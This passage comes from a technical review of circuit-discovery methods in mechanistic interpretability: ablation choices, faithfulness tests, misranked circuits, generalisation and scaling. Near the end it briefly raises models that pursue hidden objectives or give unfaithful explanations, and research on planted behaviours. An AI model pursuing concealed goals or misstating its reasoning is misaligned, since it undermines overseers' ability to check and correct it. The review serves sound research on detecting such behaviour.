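The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the answer key even when they ran their methods with resampling, which explains ACDC's imperfect score on this model. Miller and colleagues removed the edges that resampling doesn't need from the answer key. They also changed the two competing methods, subnetwork probing and HISP, to select edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.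 The same correction worked for list reversal, so ACDC's very low score there seems to have come mostly from the answer key rather than the search.

Either answer key can be right, depending on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation for one who only wants to know how the model picks the name. Rescoring a circuit under a second ablation shows how much the result depends on the choice of ablation. If the score changes a lot, the researcher has to say which question the circuit answers.

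### Six circuits against stricter tests

A faithfulness score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested two compiled circuits and four that people had found by hand. Their three strict tests check what should be true of an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, either the circuit or the full model does better at the task. If they are equivalent, each should win about half the time, and the test allows anything from 40 to 60 percent.
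- **Independence.** The experimenter removes the circuit and runs what is left. If the remainder still tends to do better on the same prompts as the full model, it contains information about the task that the circuit missed.
- **Minimality.** The experimenter removes one edge of the circuit and measures the change. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges, which presumably does nothing useful. An edge of the circuit is unnecessary if removing it matters no more than that.

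| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x's (compiled) | passed | passed | passed |
| List reversal (compiled) | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | failed | failed | passed |
| IOI | failed | failed | failed |
| Greater-than | failed | failed | failed |

The compiled circuits pass all the tests, which suggests that the tests are sensible. The two circuits in GPT-2 small, IOI and greater-than, fail all of them, even though researchers use these two most often to judge discovery methods.

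The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt, not by how much. A circuit that falls slightly short on every prompt therefore fails, while one that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes, so the test can't replace checking the spread of scores. Passing any of the strict tests means only that the data did not reveal a violation, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

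Shi and colleagues measured how far the circuits are from minimal by removing edges in order, starting with those that seemed to matter least. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of the IOI circuit without making either less faithful. This is direct evidence that the edge lists used to compute many published AUROCs contain superfluous edges. On IOI, removing more edges sometimes improved faithfulness and sometimes reduced it, probably because some heads work against the right answer.

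### Better than random circuits

Shi and colleagues also ran two easier tests on the four hand-found circuits, comparing each with 100 random circuits. A circuit passes the first test, sufficiency, if it is more faithful than at least 90 percent of the random ones. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30 percent of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90 percent.

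The IOI circuit has only about 3 percent of the edges, but even a much larger random circuit would probably miss edges that matter. If a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90 percent, it will miss about 104 of the 1,041 edges in the IOI reference, and the chance that it contains all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁴¹, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸. This is only a rough guide, because the real random circuits consisted of whole paths from input to output. Beating the random circuits shows that the IOI circuit contains edges that matter, but not that it is complete or that a careful search couldn't find a better one of the same size.

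The second test checks whether a circuit is necessary, meaning that removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, only the docstring circuit failed.

Necessity results can be misleading too. For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit by replacing its activations with those from the corrupted prompt did more damage than removing the entire model the same way. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, particularly when the replacement activations come from corrupted prompts.

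### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Even if a faithfulness score is a poor absolute measure, it might still show which of two circuits is better. Discovery methods rely on this, and so do researchers who run a method several times and keep the highest-scoring result. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption on pairs of equal-sized circuits.

They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by its KL divergence from the full model. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for greater-than, a valid year. This second measurement always used resampling, with activations from three other prompts in turn. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the lower KL divergence does worse on the held-out prompts.

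In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues used no discovery methods and instead altered the published greater-than circuit directly, swapping between 1 and 176 of its 235 edges for others. This gave 180 altered circuits and 16,110 pairs to compare. KL divergence misranked 4.4 percent of the pairs with resample ablation and 53.4 percent with zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In the pairs misranked with zero ablation, the circuit with the better KL score produced valid years 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

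The safest ablation method depended on the task. Geng and colleagues compared each published circuit with altered versions of itself. For IOI, mean ablation misranked 34 percent of the pairs and zero ablation misranked 4 percent. For greater-than, mean ablation misranked 2 percent and zero ablation misranked 56 percent.

In the second experiment, they ran four discovery methods 30 times each on IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and acronym completion, in which GPT-2 small has to produce a three-letter acronym. They then compared the different circuits that each method had found for the same task. These are the percentages of misranked pairs:

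| Discovery method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

These rates don't show which method is better. EAP-IG has the highest rate under resampling, but nearly all its circuits for IOI and greater-than are good, averaging 98 and 99.7 percent on the held-out answers. Any score will often misorder circuits this close in quality.

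The size of the errors therefore matters as much as their frequency. Under resampling, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was 0.67 percentage points, or 2 answers out of 300 (100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations). A circuit that matches the model 98 percent of the time has a sampling error of about one point on a test this size, although comparing both circuits on the same prompts reduces the error somewhat. Of the 959 misranked pairs, 36 involved a loss of at least five points, fewer than 1 percent of all the pairs compared. When activations were replaced with zeros instead, 506 pairs involved a loss that large, or nearly 10 percent.

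Changing the measure didn't help much. Under resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4 percent of the pairs and probability difference 17.6 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for KL divergence. Agreement among the measures didn't guarantee a correct ranking either, since all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 comparisons across the three ablations.

### Restoring what the ablation removed

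Geng and colleagues attribute misleading scores to what they call context distortion. The test keeps a circuit's components running but replaces some of their inputs with values from other prompts, averages or zeros. One circuit may score higher than another because it tolerates these unusual inputs better, even if it is no closer to how the model normally works.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the discovery experiment. In each, the held-out answers differed by at least half a point, and KL divergence favored the worse circuit on both sets of prompts. The repair went as follows:

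1. Group the edges outside the circuits by the component that receives them.
2. Pick some of these groups at random and restore the signals that the edges carry in the intact model. Leave both circuits and all other replacements unchanged.
3. Check whether KL divergence now favors the circuit with the better held-out answers.
4. If it does, check whether restoring the same groups also works on the other set of prompts.

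They first restored 80 percent of the groups and worked down to 5 percent, making ten attempts at each of five levels. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5 percent of the groups, typically the inputs to a single component.

The experiment shows that signals outside a circuit can change which circuit scores higher, but not that distortion is the main cause of misranking. Restoring 80 percent of the groups brings both circuits much closer to the full model, and 50 random attempts give a close ranking many chances to flip. Geng and colleagues ran no matched controls, so nobody knows how often the same procedure would reverse a *correct* ranking. If it did so nearly as often, the 96 reversals would be weak evidence that distortion caused the misrankings.

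### Whether held-out answers are a fair standard

One objection is that the held-out answers are themselves a faithfulness score: they come from a circuit with replaced inputs, so they are distorted in the same way. Under resampling, both measurements use the same kind of ablation and differ only in the prompts and the metric. The rates of 13.2 to 24.4 percent then measure how often KL divergence and answer agreement disagree, which is a weaker finding than showing that KL divergence picks the wrong mechanism.

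It isn't even clear that answer agreement is the better measure. Suppose the full model is almost undecided between two names:

| | "Mary" | "John" | Same answer as the model? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.51 | 0.49 | | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.49 | 0.51 | no | 0.0008 |
| Circuit B | 0.99 | 0.01 | yes | 1.57 |

Answer agreement favors circuit B, although circuit A reproduces the model's uncertainty almost exactly. Geng and colleagues would say that KL divergence misranks this pair, though they acknowledge that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer. Most researchers would probably prefer circuit A.

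The comparison between ablations has a related weakness. If zero ablation and resampling rank the greater-than circuits differently, zero ablation could be wrong, or the two could be testing different things, as in the compiled model that counts x's. A researcher who took the answers under zero ablation as the standard might conclude instead that resampling was wrong.

Geng and colleagues have evidence that their standard measures something real. Ten known circuits from InterpBench match their models on 97 to 100 percent of held-out answers, and the published IOI circuit matches on 99 percent. Replacing one edge of the IOI circuit barely changes its match rate, while replacing three-quarters of the edges lowers it to 48 percent. However, even the unaltered docstring circuit differs from its model on most answers.

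The known circuits also allow a check that depends less on the disputed standard. For one InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues compared the built-in circuit with 180 altered copies. KL divergence was better for the altered copy in 129 comparisons under zero ablation, two under resampling, and none under mean ablation. Because the researchers who built the model chose its circuit, a score that is usually better for a damaged copy has failed, whether or not answer agreement is the right standard. The case against zero ablation is therefore much stronger than the case against KL divergence under resampling.

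### Many circuits for one behavior

All these tests assume there is one best circuit. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to circuits by checking whether the usual criteria allow only one explanation of a behavior.

Researchers used a network small enough to check every possibility. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed its subnetworks and found many that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they found several ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

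It's easy to see how one neuron can have two readings. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of the two inputs:

| Inputs | Neuron's output | Read as OR (above 0 counts as 1) | Read as AND (only 2 counts as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both interpretations fit this neuron, and which of them can be ruled out depends on the neurons that use its output. In the trained network, more than one interpretation of the whole circuit remained possible.

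Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR. They swapped in activations from other inputs and searched the network for neurons that responded as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places. This test is stricter than reproducing the output, but it still did not show which algorithm the network uses.

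XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is very easy to reproduce. A language task with thousands of prompts rules out more circuits, but a language model also has far more circuits to rule out. Larger models do have the same problem. For example, EAP-IG produced 30 different circuits for one InterpBench program. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites recent work by Chen and colleagues, who argue that a single task in a large language model can have several faithful circuits with different structures.

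Méloux and colleagues discuss the argument that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Someone who wants to predict when a model will fail, or to change its behavior, can test directly whether a circuit helps with that. If two circuits pass, either will do. Philosophers of science also accept that one thing can have several explanations, but usually because the explanations answer different questions or simplify in different ways. The explanations of the XOR network conflict even though they answer the same question at the same level of detail.

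The reply works for claims that can be true of several circuits at once, such as "Ablating these heads stops the model from choosing the right name." It doesn't work for claims that only one circuit is correct, such as "The model chooses the name by this algorithm and no other." Edge AUROC depends on a claim of this kind, because it treats one list of edges as correct. For researchers who need a unique answer, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

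### How the comparison changes the conclusion

If several circuits fit, a claim that two models share a circuit depends on which circuits researchers extract and how they compare them. Sheng and Fu studied this in transformers with about 416 million parameters, trained to choose the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They wrote the proof rules themselves and randomized the names and irrelevant premises, so differences between circuits couldn't come from a change in the task.

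One study compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero. The two models seemed to share much of their circuits when judged by their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but their groups of connections between components had little in common, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline.

The overlap between heads depended on how the software handled ties. If only four heads in each model score above zero, and the software fills the other six places in each top-ten list with tied heads in a fixed order, the two lists can share up to six heads even if the four that matter are completely different. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

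Other findings were more stable. Sheng and Fu also trained models further by reinforcement learning, starting from different checkpoints, and compared the sizes of the resulting circuits. The size ranking stayed the same when they extracted the smallest kind of circuit again. It also stayed the same for two broader kinds when they treated a head's queries and keys as one node instead of two.

They also directly tested their claim that certain components of the sparse model help it combine rules. Some proofs combine two rules, such as proving "p and q" first and then using it to prove "(p and q) or r". They ablated the components that appeared in the circuits for these combined proofs but not in the circuits for the single rules. Accuracy fell on combined proofs but mostly held up on the single rules, which supports the claim whether or not the circuit is unique.

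### What to ask of a circuit-discovery result

A reader can check for most of these problems if the researchers report enough. These are the things to ask for:

1. **The full ablation procedure.** This includes the replacement values, the token positions, whether the researchers replaced nodes or edges, and how many prompts went into any average. A circuit made of edges needs an edge-level test.
2. **A score under a second ablation.** If the two scores differ a lot, the researchers should say which question each one answers. When there is an answer key, it should match the ablation used in the search.
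3. **The spread across prompts.** A histogram or the worst tenth of prompts will show whether an average of 90 percent hides many scores near 50 and 130. The researchers should also say whether they averaged before or after dividing.
4. **Baselines at the same size.** Random circuits are the minimum, and circuits from another discovery method are a harder test.
5. **The effect of removing parts.** Removing single edges reveals padding. Removing the whole circuit shows whether the rest of the model can still do the task.
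6. **Several runs.** Different random seeds and samples of prompts show whether the method keeps finding the same circuit. Where scores tie, the researchers should break the ties at random.
7. **Held-out prompts and a second measure.** Any gap between two circuits should be large compared with the sampling error, which a difference of 2 answers in 300 usually isn't.
8. **A claim that matches the evidence.** Reproducing the output supports a claim about behavior. A claim about the algorithm also needs tests of the intermediate steps and a comparison with at least one rival algorithm.

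Few papers will do all of this. The second ablation and the spread across prompts are good places to start because neither requires a new search or a known circuit, and either would have raised doubts about the 87 percent figure for IOI.

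## Whether results carry over to new prompts, tasks and larger models

A circuit can pass all of these checks and still describe only one model on one kind of sentence. People who use benchmark results usually want a circuit to hold when the wording changes, the best method on indirect object identification (IOI) to be a good choice for other tasks, and a method that works on GPT-2 small to work on much larger models. Some researchers have also started building circuits from learned features instead of attention heads, and results for heads may not apply to features.

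### Prompts that repeat both names

According to the published explanation of IOI, GPT-2 small finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests prompts on which that rule has no answer. One version puts "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual sentence about John and Mary, so both names occur twice. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench", so a rule that drops the most repeated name would answer "John", although the right answer is still "Mary".

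They generated 200 prompts of each kind and compared the full model with the published 26-head circuit, using averages to ablate everything outside it. They then extended the circuit to fit the new prompts. These are the logit differences, with each circuit's share of the model's score in brackets:

| Prompt | Full model | Published circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 (90%) | not needed |
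| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

The full model still scores the right name higher on the new prompts, but by a smaller margin. The published circuit hardly gets worse, so it far outperforms the model it is supposed to explain.

The ablation causes this. On the original prompts only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes the path from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads but no matching path from other words. On the new prompts "Mary" repeats too, but the ablation removes that information. The circuit therefore detects only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, and avoids predicting it. For example, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the ablated circuit. Nainani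 and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the second mention of the subject. It doesn't show up on the original prompts because only one name repeats there.

Restoring ten edges from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's score down to 77 percent of the model's. The prompts with three mentions needed twenty edges restored. When the researchers repeated the original path-patching search on the new prompts, the same heads mattered most, so the list of 26 heads carries over well. They also report that the new circuits share 92 percent (110 of 120) and 85 percent (110 of 130) of their edges with the old one. Those figures are weaker evidence, because the researchers built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one.

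The simple algorithm doesn't carry over to prompts with two repeated names, where the model seems to rely partly on word order to choose between them. It does better when the correct name comes first, and head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

### When rewording changes the circuit

Repeating a name changes the problem the model has to solve. Rewording a sentence shouldn't, but it may still change the circuit. For a method that records token positions, even swapping the two names is a problem. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* uses a separate dataset for each name order, because the scores for a position make no sense as an average when different words occupy it. (The full reference is *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025).)

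Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied rewording more directly. A discovery method can return different circuits just because the sample of prompts changed, so they first tried to reduce that noise. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient between the corrupted and clean prompts. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, and adds up the results:

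score = Σₖ gradientₖ × (activationₖ₊₁ − activationₖ).

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. CEAP gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is the effect the change had along the way. Across several samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits agreed with one another at least about as well as EAP-IG's.

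Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from different templates and compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number of edges in either. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped a lot within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They report that circuits also depend on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in a second small model. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favored singular verbs.

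Other studies found much more agreement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report an average Jaccard index of 0.80 between EAP-IG circuits from paraphrased prompts. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 89 percent of their edges. Resampling the original prompts gave only 0.56, so rewording seems to matter less than the choice of sample. But the two averages aren't quite comparable, because the resampling average includes subject–verb agreement and the paraphrasing average does not.

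*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result in larger models that rate sentences. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after rewording one task's instruction had a 75 percent edge overlap, compared with 65 to 70 percent for circuits from two halves of the original data and under 5 percent for random circuits. When the labels in the prompt were also renamed, the overlap for one set of circuits was only 39 to 56 percent, depending on circuit size.

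*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines subject–verb agreement, the same task for which Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap. The researchers copied one circuit's activations between prompts to control whether the verb was singular or plural. This worked 83 percent of the time on the original template and 81 to 88 percent on most altered versions, the exception being the one with an adverb before the verb.

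These results may not contradict each other. Wu and colleagues compare circuits from single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues average scores over a dataset. Two averages over a similar mix of templates can agree even if each template has its own circuit. Rewording an instruction is also a smaller change than restructuring a sentence. A circuit can also control the verb on a new template even if a new search on that template would choose different edges. Still, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, there is no principled way to tell in advance which templates share a circuit.

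Two circuits can use the same heads but work differently, and a score based on a list of heads would not detect the difference. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and Crovella (2026) traced the signals that make each head attend where it does. Their IOI circuits formed clusters, and the heads received different signals in each cluster, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name. Across four languages, the models reused components but often sent language-specific signals through them.

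The practical remedy is to test a circuit on templates that were not used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes such a test. For each task, it finds the circuit using 100 prompts, then tests it on 100 similar prompts and 100 with unfamiliar material, such as extra objects and places for IOI.

### Whether the best method on IOI is best elsewhere

A method can be useful even if the circuits it finds are narrow, as long as it finds a good one for each new task. *MIB* provides the best evidence on this because it applies the same methods to several tasks in one model, Llama-3.1 8B. The table shows the distance between circuit and model (CMD, where lower is better) from the April 2025 preprint. The last row gives each column's rank correlation with the IOI column, calculated from these rounded scores. A value of 1 means the methods rank in the same order in both columns, and 0 means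 the two rankings are unrelated.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP with averages | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG on nodes | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| EAP on nodes | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
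| Information flow routes | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Rank correlation with IOI | 1 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The correlations are high mostly because the four edge-level gradient methods do better than the other three on every task. Among those four, results on IOI are a poor predictor of results on other tasks. On the ARC challenge questions, plain EAP comes first, EAP with averages second, EAP-IG third and EAP-IG-activations last. EAP-IG-activations is within 0.01 of the best score on IOI but has twice EAP's error on ARC challenge.

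Three of the leading methods have nearly perfect scores on IOI in this model, so the task can't be used to choose among them. It is still useful for screening, because a method that fails on IOI probably isn't worth trying elsewhere. Researchers choosing among the leading methods need a harder task, preferably one close to the behavior they want to study.

The size of the errors doesn't carry over either. The best method has a CMD of 0.00 on IOI, the standard task, but 0.18 on the science questions in ARC challenge, so near-perfect results on IOI overstate performance on ARC challenge.

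The ranking of methods also changes between tasks for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. UGS, which learns a mask over edges, drops from joint second of ten methods on IOI to sixth on multiple choice, while EAP rises from fifth to second. The multiple-choice test is small, so some of this change may be noise. Three of the five columns for Llama also involve lettered answers, so the table covers fewer kinds of task than it seems to.

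### Tuning to the standard tasks

Methods developed on the same few tasks may end up tuned to those tasks in particular. One direct example is how O'Neill and Bui chose a threshold for how many heads to keep. For their tests of circuit performance, they used the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Computing F1 requires the published circuit, so someone studying a new behavior could not choose the threshold this way. The resulting IOI circuit has 40 heads and a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model. O'Neill and Bui found that nearly the same threshold was best for IOI and greater-than, and suggest that it might work for any circuit, but two tasks in one model are weak evidence for that.

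A different kind of leak occurs when language models that work as interpretability agents have already memorized the circuit they are asked to find. GPT-5 and Claude have both memorized the IOI circuit. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Claude named the original paper and listed the main groups of heads from memory, but it got the task backwards, writing that the model should predict the repeated name instead of the other one. An agent can therefore reproduce much of a known circuit without understanding the behavior.

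Mueller and colleagues included less-studied tasks in MIB because they suspected that discovery methods had been tuned to the well-studied ones. They didn't show that this had happened, and for most methods it remains a suspicion. EAP-IG's results count against the more pessimistic worry that methods work only on the kinds of tasks and models they were developed on. Its designers developed it on short tasks in GPT-2 small, and it still does well on science questions in a model nearly 70 times larger.

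For many methods, there is too little evidence to tell whether results carry over. Seth and colleagues describe seven of the thirteen algorithms in CircuitKIT as validated only on IOI in GPT-2 small. Those seven may work well on other tasks and models, but IOI results alone can't show whether they do.

### How the number of edges grows

Whether a method carries over to larger models depends first on whether anyone can afford to run it. Most edges in a transformer lead into attention heads, because each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and each input can receive the output of every earlier component. The count for GPT-2 small goes like this:

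1. A head in layer n, counting from 0, can receive the embedding and the outputs of 12 heads and one MLP layer from each earlier layer. That makes 1 + 13n senders, or 870 when added up over the 12 layers.
2. Each layer has 12 heads with three inputs each, so there are 36 × 870 = 31,320 edges into heads.
3. The MLP layers can receive the same 870 senders plus the heads in their own layer, which gives 870 + 144 = 1,014 edges.
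4. The output can receive the embedding and all 156 heads and MLP layers, which gives 157 edges.

The total is 32,491, the same number that *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) gives for GPT-2. Applying this count to larger models gives:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges | Compared with GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 32,491 | 1 |
| Model the size of Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,592,881 | 49 times |
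| CodeLlama-13B | 40 | 40 | 3,877,661 | 119 times |
| Chinchilla 70B | 80 | 64 | 39,667,961 | 1,221 times |

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the total number of heads. The second model has about 7 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and 49 times as many edges. (Llama-3.1 8B itself shares keys and values among groups of heads. Counting each shared input once would roughly halve its total.)

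A method that needs one run per edge, such as ACDC, therefore needs 49 times as many runs on a model of this size. If the compute per run grows in proportion to the number of parameters, each run takes about 70 times as much compute, and the whole search takes about 3,400 times as much (49 × 70). ACDC took 5.2 hours on GPT-2 small with 200 prompts, so the same search would take about two years on one graphics processor. This is a rough estimate, but better hardware use would have to shorten the search enormously to make it practical.

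Measuring every edge's effect exactly on every prompt also takes a lot of compute. Méloux and colleagues count two forward passes per edge for each prompt. With 100 prompts, that is 6.5 million passes for GPT-2 small and 319 million for the 32-layer model. They ran the exact calculation only on GPT-2 small.

Gradient methods avoid this growth in the number of passes, which is why they dominate work on larger models. However, their estimates are hard to check at that scale. Researchers can compare EAP with exact patching over the whole graph of GPT-2 small, but only on a sample of edges in a large model.

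### Circuits in models with billions of parameters

The largest early test was Google DeepMind's *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023). It studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, selects the letter of a multiple-choice answer after identifying which answer is correct. Activation patching, attention patterns and direct contributions to the logits all worked at this size, and the researchers used them to find a small set of important heads and MLP layers. They searched Chinchilla's roughly 5,200 nodes, so they did not have to test 40 million edges.

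Explaining what those nodes do was harder. The researchers found evidence that some heads attend to the correct letter partly by tracking its place in the list, such as third. On ordinary questions labeled A to D, the researchers could compress these heads' queries, keys and values a great deal without losing performance. But when they replaced the letters with random labels, list position explained only part of what the heads did. As with the IOI variants, the researchers could find the important heads, but their explanation of those heads did not fully carry over to new prompts.

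Bhaskar and colleagues used edge pruning to find circuits in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating Boolean expressions, such as "not (True and False)". They prompted the model with an instruction in one setting and with worked examples in the other. The circuit for each setting had less than 0.04 percent of the model's edges, or at most about 1,550, and matched the full model's performance. The two circuits overlapped substantially, which suggests that the model solves the problem in a similar way in both settings.

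This shows that a learned mask can find a very sparse circuit in a large model, but not that the circuit is correct, because the task has no reference circuit to compare it with. The experiment with scrambled weights also suggests that matching the model's performance is weaker evidence of a correct circuit when the mask was trained to match it.

Work on newer open models mostly stays below this size. The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters, and the study of rating circuits covers Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. New methods are often first tested on much smaller models. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) propose finding circuits by running only the answer words through the model and looking for components that respond in matching directions. They tested this on IOI, subject–verb agreement and multiple choice in four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

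Some evidence suggests that circuits become less stable as models grow. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits varied more between samples of prompts in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, changing the settings of the EAP methods sometimes produced almost entirely different circuits.

However, many of those circuits were poor. The seven IOI circuits in that comparison had sizes of 3 to 12 and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. They could differ from each other because none of them captures the mechanism. A fairer comparison between models would use equally faithful circuits and measure how much they vary.

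### From attention heads to learned features

Even a stable circuit made of attention heads can be hard to interpret, because a single head may do several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore build circuits from the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Ideally, each feature represents something recognizable, such as a plural subject.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features as the nodes of a circuit. They estimated each feature's effect with the kind of gradient methods others use for heads, and added error nodes for whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes how a person can help a classifier on new data by looking through the features in its circuit and removing those that shouldn't affect the answer. This would be difficult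 with heads, since removing a head also removes everything else it does.

To build attribution graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuit Tracing*) replaced a model's MLP layers with a trained substitute made of interpretable features, then traced how active features influence each other on a single prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which help to produce "Austin". Researchers can test such a path by changing the features in the original model. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changes the answer to "Sacramento".

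In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The published examples, including those on safety questions, therefore come from the prompts where the method worked best. The one-quarter figure is the researchers' own judgment, not a benchmark score, so it can't be compared with a faithfulness of 25 percent.

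We can learn little about attribution graphs from results on IOI or InterpBench. The known circuits in these benchmarks are made up of attention heads and MLP layers, while attribution graphs use features. A feature may combine the work of several heads or be one of many in a single MLP layer. Adding up the features in each component would give a score but discard the detail that features are supposed to provide. An attribution graph also describes one prompt, whereas most benchmark circuits cover a set of prompts.

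The published IOI circuit mostly explains why the name mover heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". Attribution graphs, as introduced in 2025, take the attention patterns from the original run as given. They can show what information moved between words but not why a head attended to a particular position, so they leave out the central step of the standard benchmark task.

A benchmark for feature circuits would also have to catch different mistakes. A feature circuit can fail because the search chose the wrong features, the autoencoder never learned the right ones, or the substitute model behaves differently from the original. Edge AUROC on a circuit of heads measures only search errors. MIB's other track does evaluate autoencoder features, but it tests whether they locate one variable, not whether a graph of them explains a behavior.

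Some tests used on head-level circuits also work for features. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compares feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B across two samples of prompts. The Jaccard index for edges was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers then averaged the feature directions in each circuit to steer the model. These steering directions were much more alike than the edges, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and had nearly the same effects on behavior. This is a small test, with only two samples, but it suggests that an intervention can be repeatable even when the exact list of edges changes.

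## Whether the benchmarks bear on behaviors that matter for safety

The behaviors that worry safety researchers are harder to define than the choice between two names in indirect object identification (IOI). A model might pursue a goal it hides from its users, or explain an answer with reasons that played no part in producing it. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods suit the crucial failures that behavioral tests handle badly. Results on IOI can't settle this, but researchers have also trained models with planted behaviors, which allow a more direct test.

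### What a hidden objective lacks

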